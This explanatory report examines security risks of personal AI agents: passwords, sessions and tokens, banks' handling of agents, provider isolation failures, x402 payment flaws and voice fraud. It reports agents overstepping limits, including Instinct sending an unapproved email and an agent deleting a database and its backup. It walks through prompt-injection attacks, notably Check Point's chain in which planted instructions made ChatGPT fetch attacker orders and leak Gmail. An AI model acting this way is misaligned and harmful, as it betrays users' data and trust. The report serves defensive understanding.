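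Zhang and colleagues want agents to record where each memory came from. A user could then find everything the agent had saved from one stranger's email, instead of guessing which notes to distrust. The user would still have to check what the agent did while a false note was in its memory, including which forms it sent and to whom.

Deleting a malicious skill is the least reliable of these repairs, because the skill may already have changed other files or installed more software. An OpenClaw owner who finds one may need to rebuild the machine from a clean copy and replace every password and access token the agent could reach.

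## Signing in for the user: passwords, tokens and open sessions

Changing a stolen password doesn't always lock a thief out. An agent may sign in with the password, work in a browser session that is still open, or use an access token that the service issued separately. Each gives a thief something different, and the user has to cancel each in a different place.

### Three ways into an account

A user who types a password into the chat, or keeps it in a file the agent can read, lets the agent sign in as the user. A thief who copies the password can do the same from any computer until the user changes it. If the account also requires a code, the thief needs that too. The service has no record that the user shared the password, so it can detect that someone else is signing in only from indirect clues, such as an unfamiliar device.

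Once a browser has signed in, the website usually gives it a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with every request so the site recognizes it. A thief who copies the cookie can often use the account without the password or a code. Some sites ask for the password again before an important change, which limits what the thief can do. The website decides how long the session lasts. A bank may end one after a few minutes of inactivity, while a shop or an email service may keep one open for weeks.

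An attacker can also exploit an open session without copying anything. If hidden instructions in an email mislead the agent, it can act on any site where it is already signed in.

With a token, the user signs in on the service's own website, which lists the permissions that the agent's provider wants. If the user accepts, the service issues a token, and the provider never receives the password. The permissions usually restrict the kind of action more than the amount of data, so a thief with a token for reading email may be able to open the whole archive. Tokens often expire after about an hour, but the provider may also hold a refresh token, which it can use to get new ones for months, and a thief who breaks into the provider's systems might steal both.

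| | Password | Open session | Access token |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a thief obtains | Usually the whole account, if the thief can pass any code check | Whatever the signed-in browser can reach, often without another code | The actions that the token permits |
| How long it works | Until the user changes it | Until it expires or the site ends it | Often about an hour, or much longer with a refresh token |
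| Can the service tell the agent from the user? | Not reliably | Not reliably | Yes, because it issued the token to a particular app |
| How the user withdraws it | Change the password and end open sessions | Sign out, preferably on all devices | Remove the app in the service's settings |

Signing out on all devices matters if a thief has copied the cookie. Deleting the cookie from the agent's browser removes only that copy, and the thief's copy may keep working until the website cancels the session.

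Payments can use limited credentials too. According to OpenAI's *Mga note ng pag-release* (2026), the Filipino edition of its release notes, ChatGPT Wallet gives a dot a substitute for the user's card details at checkout, so neither the dot nor the merchant receives the real ones. Before each purchase, the user reviews the merchant, items and total, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan. An intercepted substitute would probably be less useful to a thief than the card number.

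### How dots sign in

Until August 25, 2026, OpenAI's cloud browser, which carries out tasks for the user on a remote computer, would not sign in to websites. The technology news site Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI then added a form where the user could enter a username and password. Since December 2, ChatGPT dots have also been able to use saved logins. These can come from ChatGPT's own password manager, 1Password or the phone's password manager, according to Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

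By default, the agent needs the user's permission to open a new site. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, written for the browser in ChatGPT Work before dots could use saved logins, describes two looser settings. One lets ChatGPT assess each address and ask only if it seems unsafe, and the other allows every site, which OpenAI advises against. When the browser reaches a sign-in page, a separate model checks the sign-in request for signs of phishing before the user sees it.

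With 1Password, the user then picks a saved login, checks the website's address and approves the request. 1Password supplies the password without showing it to the model. 1Password says that in its similar integration with Claude, it fills in a login only on a page that matches the website saved with that login, and Claude stops reading the page until 1Password has submitted the form. If the login fails, 1Password clears the form before Claude resumes reading. That integration runs on the user's Mac, so some details probably differ for a dot in the cloud.

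If the model never receives the password, hidden instructions can't make the dot reveal it, and the dot can't save it in its memory. Matching the address also helps against imitation websites, which a hurried person might not notice. Neither measure protects a password that the user pastes into the chat or puts in a document.

The protection also does little once the dot has signed in, because the session stays open until it expires. Suppose the three-account user approves a login to the patient portal on Monday so that the dot can reschedule an appointment. On Thursday, an attacker emails the dot instructions to collect the user's test results. If the session is still open, the dot can get them without requesting the login again, and the default check on new sites won't help because the user has already allowed the portal.

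OpenAI restricts what a dot can do in an open session. Xcelcor reports that users must take over for the most sensitive actions, such as transferring money or changing a password, and that OpenAI designed dots to ask before making a payment or booking. These limits make it harder for an attacker to take money or lock the user out of an account. They protect the portal less, because an attacker there may only want the dot to read a page.

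1Password acknowledges that its guarantees don't cover "the agent's behavior once a session exists". In the Claude integration, it discards an approved login when the agent's session ends, or after nine hours at most, and asks the user to approve it again in the next session. These limits apply to the copy of the login that 1Password has released to its browser extension. They don't shorten the website session, so an agent that is still signed in there doesn't need to ask 1Password again.

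To sign a dot out of a website, the user has to clear that site's cookies under "Cloud browser" in ChatGPT's settings. Disconnecting 1Password stops the dot from getting more logins through it, but users should not expect this to close sessions the dot has already opened. Xcelcor found no OpenAI help page about ChatGPT's own password manager, so it could not tell readers how to remove a login saved there. OpenAI has not published a list of the websites where dots can sign in.

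These sessions are on OpenAI's computers, so malware that copies cookies from the user's laptop won't find them. But a thief who gets into the user's ChatGPT account could give orders to a dot that is already signed in to several other accounts. In September OpenAI added a security history that shows when, where and on what kind of device someone signed in to an account. This could help a user notice such a thief, though perhaps only after the thief had used the dot.

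### Agents inside bank accounts

Mills (2026) reported for Axios in *Scoop* that by October 2026, large US banks were finding AI agents in their customers' accounts. In most cases the customer had given the agent a username and password. The banks considered this access unauthorized even when the customer had agreed to it, because most of them require customers to log in themselves. Mills's sources also described agents that contacted call centres or seemed to do things their users had not asked for.

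The article relies mainly on unnamed sources, gives no number of accounts and reports no stolen money. Morgan Stanley has started blocking outside agents, but a spokesperson said the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This doesn't necessarily contradict the other reports, since an agent that a customer has authorized isn't necessarily rogue. One bank executive told Mills that their bank struggled to tell whether a customer had authorized an agent or the agent had gained access some other way.

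Six days later, Keverenge (2026) reported in *Bank of America is begging customers not to hand their passwords* that the bank had emailed customers to ask them not to share their banking usernames or passwords with AI assistants. The bank also warned that customers might be responsible for what an agent did with access they had chosen to give it, subject to consumer protections.

A password manager addresses part of the bank's concern, since the agent no longer has a copy of the password, but it doesn't necessarily help the bank recognize the agent. 1Password (2026) gives each agent its own digital key in a service it launched in October, but the agent uses that key to identify itself to 1Password. The bank's website still receives the customer's ordinary username and password.

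### Why fraud checks lose their value

Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026) points out that banks designed their fraud checks assuming a human is behind every session. That assumption is wrong when an agent is working for an honest customer, even though there is no fraud.

*Blinded by the AI Agent* (2025), by Transmit Security, which sells fraud protection, describes how banks profile a customer's device from details such as the browser, the operating system and stored cookies. A bank may treat a login from an unfamiliar device as riskier and ask for a one-time code or the answer to a security question.

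A cloud agent signs in from a computer that the bank has never linked to the customer, and many other customers' agents may use almost identical computers, so even a legitimate login looks suspicious. The bank can learn to accept the agent's computer, but then a thief who takes over the agent is also less likely to be flagged.

Banks may also look at how someone types, moves the mouse or hesitates. A customer following a scammer's instructions over the phone, for example, may pause in unusual places. When an agent operates the account, the bank observes the agent's behaviour instead, which may be much the same whether the order came from the customer, a relative with the customer's phone or a stranger's email. The time of a login is also less informative, because an agent can work while its user sleeps.

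When honest customers sign in through agents, automation becomes a weaker sign of fraud, even if criminals don't change their methods. Suppose a bank receives a million logins a day, of which criminals make 100, 80 of them with automated software. If only 20 honest logins are automated, 80 percent of automated logins are criminal, and the bank can investigate them all. If agents instead make 1 percent of honest customers' logins, the bank would have about 10,000 automated logins to investigate, and fewer than one in a hundred would be criminal.

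The bank could restore some of the check's value by blocking every agent it detects, but it would turn away customers who want to use one. It could also give agents a separate way to access accounts. An expert quoted by American Banker urged banks to send agents through a controlled "choke point" until regulators set rules. Robinhood, a US investment app, already offers separate accounts for agents, with isolated funds, spending limits and a switch to stop the agent, although its customers bear the risk. These controls can limit losses even when Robinhood can't tell who gave the agent its instructions.

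OpenAI has taken a small step towards making its agents recognizable by giving website operators instructions for letting its cloud browser through their security if they choose. A bank that followed them could let ChatGPT in while still blocking other automated traffic, but it would not know whether ChatGPT was acting on the customer's wishes.

### The dispute over open banking

Companies that make agents argue that the agents need access to people's accounts to be of much use. "Most of the work people want help with lives inside their accounts", Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, said in 1Password's October announcement. Bank executives who spoke to Mills accepted that customers will want to use agents, but thought it was still too risky to allow much.

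Read-only access is the most obvious compromise. According to Mills, most banks already allow it for agents or are moving toward it, and they have long provided it to budgeting apps such as Quicken. ChatGPT's Finances feature has read-only access through Plaid, and OpenAI extended the feature to free users in the United States on October 2. A thief who gained this access could learn a lot about the customer but could not use it to send money.

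There was a similar dispute over budgeting apps before agents existed. Many of these apps used to ask for customers' bank passwords and copy the figures from the bank's web pages, a practice called screen scraping. Banks disliked it for much the same reasons they now dislike agents that log in. Data links, an arrangement often called open banking, gave the apps the information without the password and let the bank see which app was requesting the data.

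Akoya's *Your customers' AI agents are coming* (2026) warns banks that without such links, they may already have a limited view of the agents their customers use. Akoya runs an open-banking network, so it gains when banks adopt these links. Its reasoning is still plausible, because a customer who can't connect an agent through a link can give the agent their password instead.

US law is unclear on whether a bank must provide a link. Section 1033 of the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act requires banks to give consumers their account information on request, subject to rules from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The bureau's main rule, issued in October 2024, would have required banks to share the data with apps that a customer authorized, through a dedicated interface and without charging a fee. An app could not have used the customer's own login at that interface, and its permission would have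 lapsed after a year unless the customer renewed it.

A bank in Kentucky and two banking associations sued on the day the bureau issued the rule. Under new leadership, the bureau first agreed that the court should strike the rule down, then decided to rewrite it. In August 2025 it asked for comments on whether banks should be able to charge for access and who may request the data for a customer. In October 2025 a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule until the bureau had finished reconsidering it. The order left access dependent on agreements between banks and data companies, and some of those agreements involve fees. In September 2025, for example, Plaid agreed to pay JPMorgan for access.

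Whether a company that offers an AI agent may request the data depends on how the act defines a consumer. The definition covers an individual or "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of" one. Congress wrote it long before anyone sold AI agents, and banks have argued that it includes only representatives with a close legal duty to the customer, such as trustees. If they are right, a company may have no right to the data even when the customer has authorized its software. The 2024 rule read the definition more broadly and would have let an authorized company collect the data.

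The 2024 rule concerned information and did not require banks to carry out transfers that an app requested. An agent that pays bills from a bank account would still have needed either a separate agreement with the bank or the customer's login. Banks in the United Kingdom, by contrast, must let regulated companies read account data and start payments that the customer has approved.

Banks also have commercial reasons to control how customers reach their accounts. Open Banker's *Who Does the Agent Work For?* observes that 77 percent of consumers manage their accounts mainly through digital channels that banks built and own. It argues that banks earlier let companies such as PayPal take over everyday payments and the customer information they reveal. If people start asking an agent about their money instead of opening the bank's app, the bank could lose direct contact with them as well. These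 commercial reasons don't make the security concerns false, but they are a reason to check whether a bank that blocks agents offers customers a safer way to connect one.

### Disconnecting Instinct

Early users of Instinct, a personal agent from Spear Street Technology, found that withdrawing access can be harder than giving it. People use Instinct by text message or WhatsApp, and it can connect to their email, messages and calendars, as well as their device's sound and screen. In August 2026 it was available by invitation only.

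TechCrunch reported testers' complaints about Instinct's AI assistant on August 24. ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026), an AI-generated summary of that report, says the assistant kept summarizing a tester's inbox after the tester had disconnected it. At first, testers also could not delete the Gmail data the assistant had indexed. The AI Downside's *Instinct's AI Assistant Sent an Email Nobody Approved* (2026) adds that the inbox material was still appearing hours after the tester revoked access. These accounts describe individual experiences with an early product and do not establish the cause.

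One possible cause is that Instinct still had access to the mailbox, for instance because disconnecting it in the app had not cancelled the token at Google. Another is that it was using email it had copied earlier. Cancelling a token stops new requests to Google but doesn't remove email already on Instinct's servers. A user can often tell which has happened by checking whether the agent can summarize a message that arrived after the disconnection. If it can, it still has some way into the mailbox.

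An agent could still have other access after the user fully disconnects Gmail. ClawBeat reports that Instinct fetched sign-up codes by itself to finish tasks. If an agent uses such a code to open an account on another site, disconnecting the mailbox doesn't close that account or end the agent's session there. Instinct's terms also allow it to collect screen captures and keyboard input. Unless the software leaves out password fields, these could include passwords the user never meant to share, and the user would have to change them.

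The terms also give the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to use people's material for training AI models, so it can still claim the right to use what it has already collected after a user disconnects. By late October, 1Password listed Instinct among the companies working on its sign-in service for agents. The service could keep passwords away from the agent, but it would not affect stored copies of email.

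In a different complaint, Katie Jacobs Stanton, the founder of the investment firm Moxxie Ventures, said that Instinct had sent an "innocuous" email on her behalf. The AI Downside reports that nobody had approved it. Instinct could not have sent the email with a narrower token that allowed it only to read her email.

A Gmail user who wants to leave an agent like Instinct can start by removing it in their Google account settings. Google can then refuse the agent's requests even if the agent's company does not cooperate, and the user can check that the app is no longer listed. Deleting any data the agent has already copied is up to the company, and the user normally cannot confirm that it has done so.

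## Weak interfaces that mix up users or sessions

A programming mistake at the provider can expose a user's data even if the user keeps passwords away from the agent and cancels every old token. The mistake may have nothing to do with the language model. Web services gave records to the wrong people long before AI agents were on the market, often because a developer had left out a check on who was requesting them.

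### Checks that developers leave out

Two checks normally protect a private record. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether that person may have what they are asking for. Suppose a patient signs in to a clinic's portal to see her test results. If the portal's API checks that she has signed in but not that the result she requests is hers, she can retrieve other patients' results too. Security engineers call this fault broken object-level authorization. Long random record numbers make other patients' results harder to find, but they don't replace the ownership check.

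*It Wasn't the AI Model That Was Breached* (Kang, 2026) describes RufRoot, a flaw that left 233 agent tools open to people who had not signed in. Kang also describes a flaw in the agent software Paperclip that let anyone who registered an account run commands on its server, because two routes to the same function applied different authorization rules.

Session hijacking means taking over someone else's session, for example with a copied cookie. It is possible when a service does not check that the session identifier, such as the value in the cookie, comes from the browser or program that originally received it. The service can tie the identifier to a key stored on the user's device, so that a copy is useless elsewhere. It can also issue a new identifier at each sign-in, which stops an attacker from reusing one obtained earlier.

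An isolation failure lets one user's data or commands reach another user's account or workspace. Providers serve many customers from the same machines, so each shared component has to keep track of whose data it is handling. The failure occurs when a component does not check that the data belongs to the account receiving it.

An interface can expose one user's data to another without an attacker. In March 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. CPO Magazine explains that ChatGPT users shared a pool of connections to a temporary data store, and if someone cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the next user of that connection could receive the first user's data. According to OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage*, during a nine-hour period some subscribers could also see another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, card expiry date and last four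 card digits. The company estimated that this affected 1.2 percent of the subscribers active in that period.

### What one agent session can reach

A similar mistake could do more damage now. If a user has connected medical, email and bank accounts to an agent, an attacker who steals one session can see the user's medical record, inbox and bank balance, as well as the agent's notes.

The clinic's own checks do little to help, because the access token the agent uses to request the test results is valid and belongs to the right patient. Only the agent's provider is likely to have the information to notice that someone else gave the order. An approval step may not help either, because the intruder can approve the request if it appears in the stolen session. A fingerprint or face scan on the user's phone, which ChatGPT Wallet requires for purchases, is a better safeguard.

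An agent provider also has more to keep separate than an ordinary website does, because it may store each user's access tokens, memory, working files and open browser sessions. If it gave one user's agent another user's email token, the agent could read the wrong inbox, and the email service would record a normal, authorized request.

### Health records behind one patient's login

In 2021 the security researcher Alissa Knight tested three interfaces that supplied medical records to 48 apps and services. All three used FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data. Knight could reach more than four million patient and clinician records with a single patient's login. The interfaces authenticated the patient but did not restrict the login to that patient's own data.

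The problems were mainly at companies that collect records from many clinics and pass them to apps, rather than in the clinics' own record systems. A personal agent that combines records from several clinics does a similar job, so its provider could have the same problems. Approov, which sells security for apps and APIs, sponsored the research. The results are five years old and don't show how common the problems are today.

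Patients have also found such faults by accident. In 2020 a user of Babylon, a British app for seeing a doctor online, found that he could open recordings of other patients' video consultations. Babylon confirmed the breach and blamed a software error.

### A service shared by separate ChatGPT workspaces

In September 2026 Check Point described a more complicated isolation failure in ChatGPT that also depended on prompt injection. ChatGPT runs programs in closed workspaces, which OpenAI had designed so that one account's workspace could not contact another's. But programs often need extra software packages, so OpenAI let every workspace fetch them from the same internal service.

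The package service also let a workspace attach notes to an item and read the notes already there, but it did not check whether the reader and the writer belonged to the same account. TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages* quotes the researchers, who compared the notes to a "shared clipboard" between workspaces that should have been isolated from each other. The researchers confirmed that one account could read what another had written moments earlier.

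To reach a victim's email through this channel, an attacker first had to get an instruction into the victim's conversation. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* (2026) lists three ways this could happen: the victim could paste in a malicious prompt, open a shared conversation that contained one, or use a custom GPT whose creator had hidden one in its configuration. The instruction told ChatGPT to check the package service for further instructions.

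The victim then only had to send an ordinary message. ChatGPT answered it, but also fetched the attacker's instruction, carried it out with the victim's permissions, and left the result where the attacker's ChatGPT account could read it. In the demonstration, the instruction was to retrieve email from the victim's connected Gmail account. A victim with no connected apps would have been less exposed, but the attacker could still have obtained the conversation and its files.

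The victim had little chance of noticing. According to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026), the only visible sign was a label beside the answer, and ChatGPT recorded that label after it had read the mailbox.

The stolen email could reach the attacker without leaving OpenAI's systems, so blocking the workspaces' internet traffic would not have stopped the September attack. The name-lookup channel that Check Point Research had reported in March, by contrast, carried data to an outside server. Even blocking everything except a few necessary services might have failed in September, because the package service would probably have been one of the exceptions. That service needed its own rule that let workspaces fetch packages but not leave anything there for one another.

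OpenAI confirmed that it had shut down the affected service, and the channel was closed by the time Check Point finished its report. The published reports describe a demonstration on test accounts and mention no email stolen from real users. However, Check Point says it demonstrated the weakness before the events that led to the compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and that both cases began with the same shared service.

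### Why "session hijacking" overstates the finding

According to eSecurity Planet's headline, attackers could "Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session", and according to TechRadar's, the bug let strangers read Gmail messages. Both articles explain that the attacker needed a planted instruction, but someone who reads only the headlines could conclude that any ChatGPT user with a connected mailbox was exposed to any stranger.

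In ordinary session hijacking, the attacker obtains the victim's session identifier and can then use the account directly. Check Point's attacker had no such identifier and could not enter a chosen victim's account. The attacker controlled the victim's ChatGPT through the planted instruction, which made it look for the attacker's orders. The shared service carried those orders and the results between the accounts.

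Signing out on all devices stops a thief who has copied a session identifier, but it would not have removed an instruction from a shared conversation or a custom GPT. The victim would have had to stop using that conversation or GPT. A list of recent sign-ins would not have revealed the attack, because the attacker never signed in as the victim.

The precondition narrows the attack, but it was not especially hard to meet, because people regularly copy prompts from websites and try custom GPTs made by strangers. Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider". The term fits better than "hijacked session" because the assistant uses access its user legitimately gave it.

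### Another person's records, or invented ones

A chatbot that displays what looks like a stranger's medical record may have leaked it or made it up. Adam Uzonyi, who runs a programming school, received detailed information from ChatGPT that had not come from his account or files. He believed it was another user's data, including health information, and reported it to OpenAI through Bugcrowd, a company that handles reports of security flaws and pays rewards for them.

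OpenAI's program first closed the report as not reproducible. According to Uzonyi (2026) in *URGENT*, a related report was then marked as a duplicate, but a later internal review confirmed a technical problem that "occurred only in narrow conditions". OpenAI fixed the problem, and the report received the program's highest priority rating and a $2,000 reward.

The fix and the reward are good evidence of a real fault, but they do not show whether ChatGPT exposed a real patient's record. In one part of his paper, Uzonyi describes the data as confirmed to be authentic, but according to the paper's chronology, OpenAI did not confirm this. OpenAI also did not confirm that the content belonged to another user or included personal or health information. It acknowledged only that he had seen unexpected output that appeared to contain potentially sensitive information unrelated to his conversation.

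Uzonyi offers two possible causes. Providers store and reuse some of the model's earlier computations to save time, and a mix-up in that process could have brought one user's text into another user's conversation. Alternatively, a search of uploaded files may have failed to exclude files from other accounts. He had no access to OpenAI's systems and did not test either explanation. He later wrote that no hostile instruction was involved, although the report's title mentions prompt injection.

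He argues that when an output contains specific details, such as dates, identifiers and diagnostic codes, reviewers should compare it with real records before they close a report. This is sensible, but the details alone prove little, because language models can invent a patient with a plausible name, a date of birth and a consistent set of test results. Finding a real person with that name wouldn't settle the matter either, since an invented name may happen to belong to someone.

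The provider is in a much better position to find out, because it can search stored files and logs for the same text, then check whether the two accounts used the same equipment at about the same time. If it finds a match, it also knows whom to warn. Without this check, a real patient may never learn that a stranger has read their record.

A September 2026 report about a document in an answer from the personal agent Instinct remains unproven because the evidence does not show whether the document leaked from elsewhere or the model invented it. Uzonyi's case is stronger because OpenAI found and fixed a technical fault, though it did not confirm whose data, if anyone's, he had seen.

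### Payment software that accepted any amount

Missing checks can also cost an agent's user money directly. x402 is an open standard that lets software pay for data or a service as part of a web request, without a person approving each payment. The website replies to the request with a price and a recipient. The agent's payment software then signs a payment in digital tokens and resends the request. A separate service called a facilitator checks the payment and submits it to a blockchain, a shared public ledger.

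In October 2026 the security company V12 disclosed 25 flaws in the code that the x402 Foundation provides for developers, three of which it rated critical. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw* (2026) describes the missing check in each:

| Missing check | Possible result | Who could lose |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the price is within a spending limit | A dishonest website asks for the agent's full balance of a token, and the agent signs the payment | The agent's user |
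| Whether a transaction actually moves money | The facilitator accepts a transaction that pays nothing | The merchant |
| Whether a login message is for the website that requested it | A dishonest website gets the agent to sign a login for a different one | The agent's user |

The missing spending limit endangered only agents that signed payments automatically and whose developers had not set a limit. The false-payment flaw affected one version of the code, on one blockchain. The login flaw comes closest to session hijacking, because the dishonest website could use the signed message to impersonate the agent's user elsewhere.

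The foundation fixed all three on August 18, two months before V12 described them publicly. By default, the software now pays no more than $1 at a time and uses only US dollar tokens that it recognizes. Neither V12 nor the foundation has reported any attacks. Some agents may still run the old code, though, because the foundation issued no security advisory for these flaws. When The Hacker News checked on October 23, two sources developers commonly use to find unsafe packages had no warning about the old versions.

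Facilitators run by other organizations have had problems too. *When HTTP 402 Meets the Blockchain* (2026) reports that tests of 15 major facilitators found 31 previously unknown vulnerabilities, which the researchers disclosed to the maintainers. None of this affects the three-account user's bank account, which does not use x402. But blockchain payments usually can't be disputed the way card purchases can, so a limit that applies before the agent pays matters more.

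### Do most agent breaches come from familiar faults?

Kang argues that recent agent incidents came from weaknesses in authentication, authorization and input validation, which security engineers have known about for years. On this view, companies should examine the access controls around a model before the model itself.

Kang's five cases can't show that this is true of agent breaches in general. Kang works for Xint, which sells security testing, and chose the cases to illustrate the argument. Two of them involved prompt injection, in which an agent followed text from an outsider. Kang replies that excessive permissions made the damage worse, which is a good reason to limit permissions but doesn't make the model's behaviour irrelevant. In a third, an agent deleted a company's database and its backup in nine seconds with no attacker involved.

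Larger collections exist for OpenClaw. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) sorts 470 security advisories from January 31 to April 15, 2026 by the part of the software they affected.

| Part of OpenClaw | Advisories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, which authenticates and connects the other parts | 121 | 25.7% |
| Message channels, which decide whose messages to accept | 119 | 25.3% |
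| Filter for commands the agent wants to run | 77 | 16.4% |
| Tool handling | 69 | 14.7% |
| Barrier around the programs the agent runs | 39 | 8.3% |
| Skills and plugins | 28 | 6.0% |
| Text the model reads | 11 | 2.3% |
| Everything else | 6 | 1.3% |

Many of the faults in the message channels occurred because OpenClaw decided whether to trust a sender by details that people can change on the messaging platform. A stranger could therefore pass as someone the owner had approved. This is an ordinary authentication mistake, and a better language model would not correct it.

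However, the table shows where the faults were, and a fault in the gateway isn't always one of authentication. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email*, Akhond, Khatun and Uddin (2026) instead classified weaknesses by cause, using 162 Reddit posts and 180 reports from OpenClaw's code repository. They found 521 instances of known types of software weakness, concentrated in access control, exposed data, unsafe execution and injection, which includes older attacks such as feeding commands to a program. Several of the most common kinds were not faults of authentication or authorization.

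Neither study counts breaches. An advisory describes a flaw that someone could exploit, and Akhond and colleagues did not confirm that the reported weaknesses were exploitable. Advisories also tend to cover faults that a developer can fix with an update. No update can fix a model's tendency to follow planted instructions, so the 2.3 percent figure for the text the model reads probably understates how much that text matters. A single attack can also depend on both an isolation failure and a prompt injection. Check Point's attack could be counted as either, and fixing either fault would have stopped it.

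The claim is best supported for OpenClaw's own code, where it has practical consequences. *ASTELD* (2026) cites reports of about 500,000 OpenClaw installations reachable from the internet, including more than 15,000 that strangers could take over through known flaws. Owners can install updates and block outside connections to the gateway. Users of Muse and dots can't inspect or repair the provider's software, and no comparable public collection of advisories shows which faults are most common there. But they can disconnect accounts the agent doesn't need, which limits what another user or an intruder could reach if the provider's checks fail.

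## Deception by phone and voice

In a phone call, a person or a program has to judge who is speaking, whereas a website can check an access token against its records. Personal agents now take part in such calls. ABC News lists calling customer service among Muse's functions. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese edition of its launch announcement, describes voice calls in which users can talk through a problem with their dot. According to ClawBeat, Instinct can use sound from a user's device.

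Discussions of AI voice fraud often conflate four situations that differ in which person or program the attacker deceives. A defence that works in one may not help in another.

| Situation | Who or what the attacker deceives | Identity check that fails | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A caller pretends to be the user | The user's agent, a bank or a clinic | Recognizing the user by voice or personal details | Balances, test results, control of a bank card |
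| The agent phones a business and a dishonest person answers | The agent | Confirming that the number and the person belong to the business | Details the agent gives to complete the task, such as an insurance number |
| Recorded or background sound carries instructions | The agent | Telling the user's speech from other sound | Anything the agent can read or do |
| A scammer phones the user with an AI voice | The user | Recognizing a relative, a bank employee or the agent by ear | Money, passwords, one-time codes |

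### Callers who pretend to be the user

An agent that took calls from any phone and recognized its owner by voice would be vulnerable to voice cloning, the production of speech that imitates a particular person. If the user instead talks to the agent in an app that is already signed in, the login identifies the user, so a cloned voice doesn't help an attacker. Someone holding the unlocked phone can use the agent without imitating anyone.

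Some banks already recognize customers by voice, comparing the caller's speech with a stored voiceprint, a mathematical description of how the customer sounds. Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, tested cloned voices against this type of check. They trained three freely available cloning programs on 20 minutes of real speech from each of 50 Mandarin speakers. They set the check to accept a real stranger's voice only about once in 10,000 attempts, but it accepted 43.1, 56.2 and 82.7 percent of the imitations from the three programs.

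The paper's abstract refers to commercial verification systems, but the only results are for a model the researchers trained themselves on public recordings. A bank's own system might do better, especially if it also considers which phone the customer is calling from. The attacker also needs a sample of the victim's speech, and twenty minutes of it is hard to find for most people who don't host a podcast or something similar, although an agent that stores sound from its user's device could hold that much. Some cloning programs need less than two minutes, but Hong and colleagues did not test samples that short.

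A bank could add a detector for synthetic speech. Hong and colleagues measured one detector's equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where it accepts fake speech as often as it rejects real speech. The rate was 0.83 percent on speech from the three cloning programs used in training, but 24.84 percent on 326 recordings that included speech from eight unfamiliar programs. With the higher error rate, the bank would turn away about a quarter of its real customers and accept about a quarter of the fakes. Background noise also raised the error rate, to 16.24 percent, but training the detector on noisy recordings reduced it to 2.55 percent.

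Many businesses verify callers by asking for personal details, and an AI voice agent may do the asking. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 voice agents in the role of a card-support representative at a fictional bank. Simulated callers went through 100 scenarios three times with each agent, for 3,300 calls in total. Before sharing anything, the agent had to obtain the last four digits of a card, the caller's name, and either the address or the phone number on file, and it had to reveal nothing if the details did not match.

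| What the caller tried | Calls the agents handled correctly, out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Invoking a branch manager to skip the check | 33 |
| Applying pressure with a bank employee's supposed authority | 32 |
| Claiming to have passed the check already | 29 |
| Asking which detail was wrong | 13 |
| Failing the check repeatedly | 11 |
| Asking for the name or address on file | 11 |

The agents were good at refusing callers who tried to skip the identity check, but they often helped those callers prepare for another attempt. For example, an agent might reveal that the name was right and the address was wrong, leaving the caller with only the address to find. The agents also dropped safeguards under pressure. The bank's rules required them to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it, but when callers insisted on a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly.

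Meyer and colleagues work for Veris AI, the company that runs the test platform. A language model graded the calls, and no human checked its accuracy. The results also count calls that did not connect as failures, but those are too rare to explain the low scores.

A bank can prevent some of these leaks by keeping the correct answers away from the voice agent. In *Aegis*, Li, Chen and Wei (2026) tested seven audio models on simulated phone lines for a bank, an IT help desk and a delivery company. An automated attacker held 250 conversations with each model, using personas such as an impatient customer and a confused elderly person. The agent could read customer records directly in one design, while in the other it could only query the database and receive limited results.

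When the agent had direct access, the attacker got past the identity check in 9.2 to 18.0 percent of attempts, depending on the model, and obtained private data in 13.6 to 27.8 percent. When the agent could only make queries, both rates fell to zero for all seven models. An agent that never sees the answer to a security question can't reveal it or accept a wrong answer as close enough. The restriction was less effective against callers who sought powers they weren't entitled to, such as a higher credit limit. They still succeeded in up to 14.8 percent of attempts.

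These rates may understate what a skilled criminal could do, since human attackers got past the identity check more often than the automated attacker. On the other hand, companies have released newer models than those Li and colleagues tested. Neither database design stops a caller who knows the right answers, which a thief may have found in the user's inbox.

Clinics also use voice agents for intake and appointment reminders, but neither study tested one, so it is unclear how often such an agent would read a test result to the wrong person. A clinic that asks callers only for a name and date of birth would be easy to deceive, because a single appointment email may contain both.

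All three studies used recordings or simulated calls and appeared before Muse and dots were released to the public. None of them documents a criminal impersonating someone to a personal agent.

### Calls the agent makes

In October 2024, an OpenAI employee showed reporters an AI travel agent that phoned a fictional chocolate shop, played by the employee, and placed an order (Semafor, *new openai update brings advanced voice features to any app*). Two years later, consumers can buy this kind of service. Keverenge (2026) reported in November, in *Meta brings Pixel-like Call for Me features to Muse for $20/month*, that Muse could phone restaurants, insurers, cable companies and other US businesses for paying subscribers. Instinct offers calls through a service called Concierge. Grok Bot, another AI assistant, can also call individuals who have agreed to receive its calls.

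An agent that calls the wrong number may give private data to a fraudster. Suppose the three-account user asks an agent to query a hospital bill, and the agent gets a number for the billing office from a fraudulent web page. The person who answers asks for the patient's date of birth and insurance number to "find the account". A real billing office would ask for the same details, so the request does not look suspicious. The agent can answer immediately because it has access to the patient portal.

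Even at an honest business, the person who answers the phone can be dishonest. They might steal a card number by writing it down, or give the agent instructions like those in a planted email. ClawBeat reports that Instinct's terms authorize it to enter into binding agreements for its user, so a dishonest salesperson may need only the agent's spoken consent to claim that the user has bought something.

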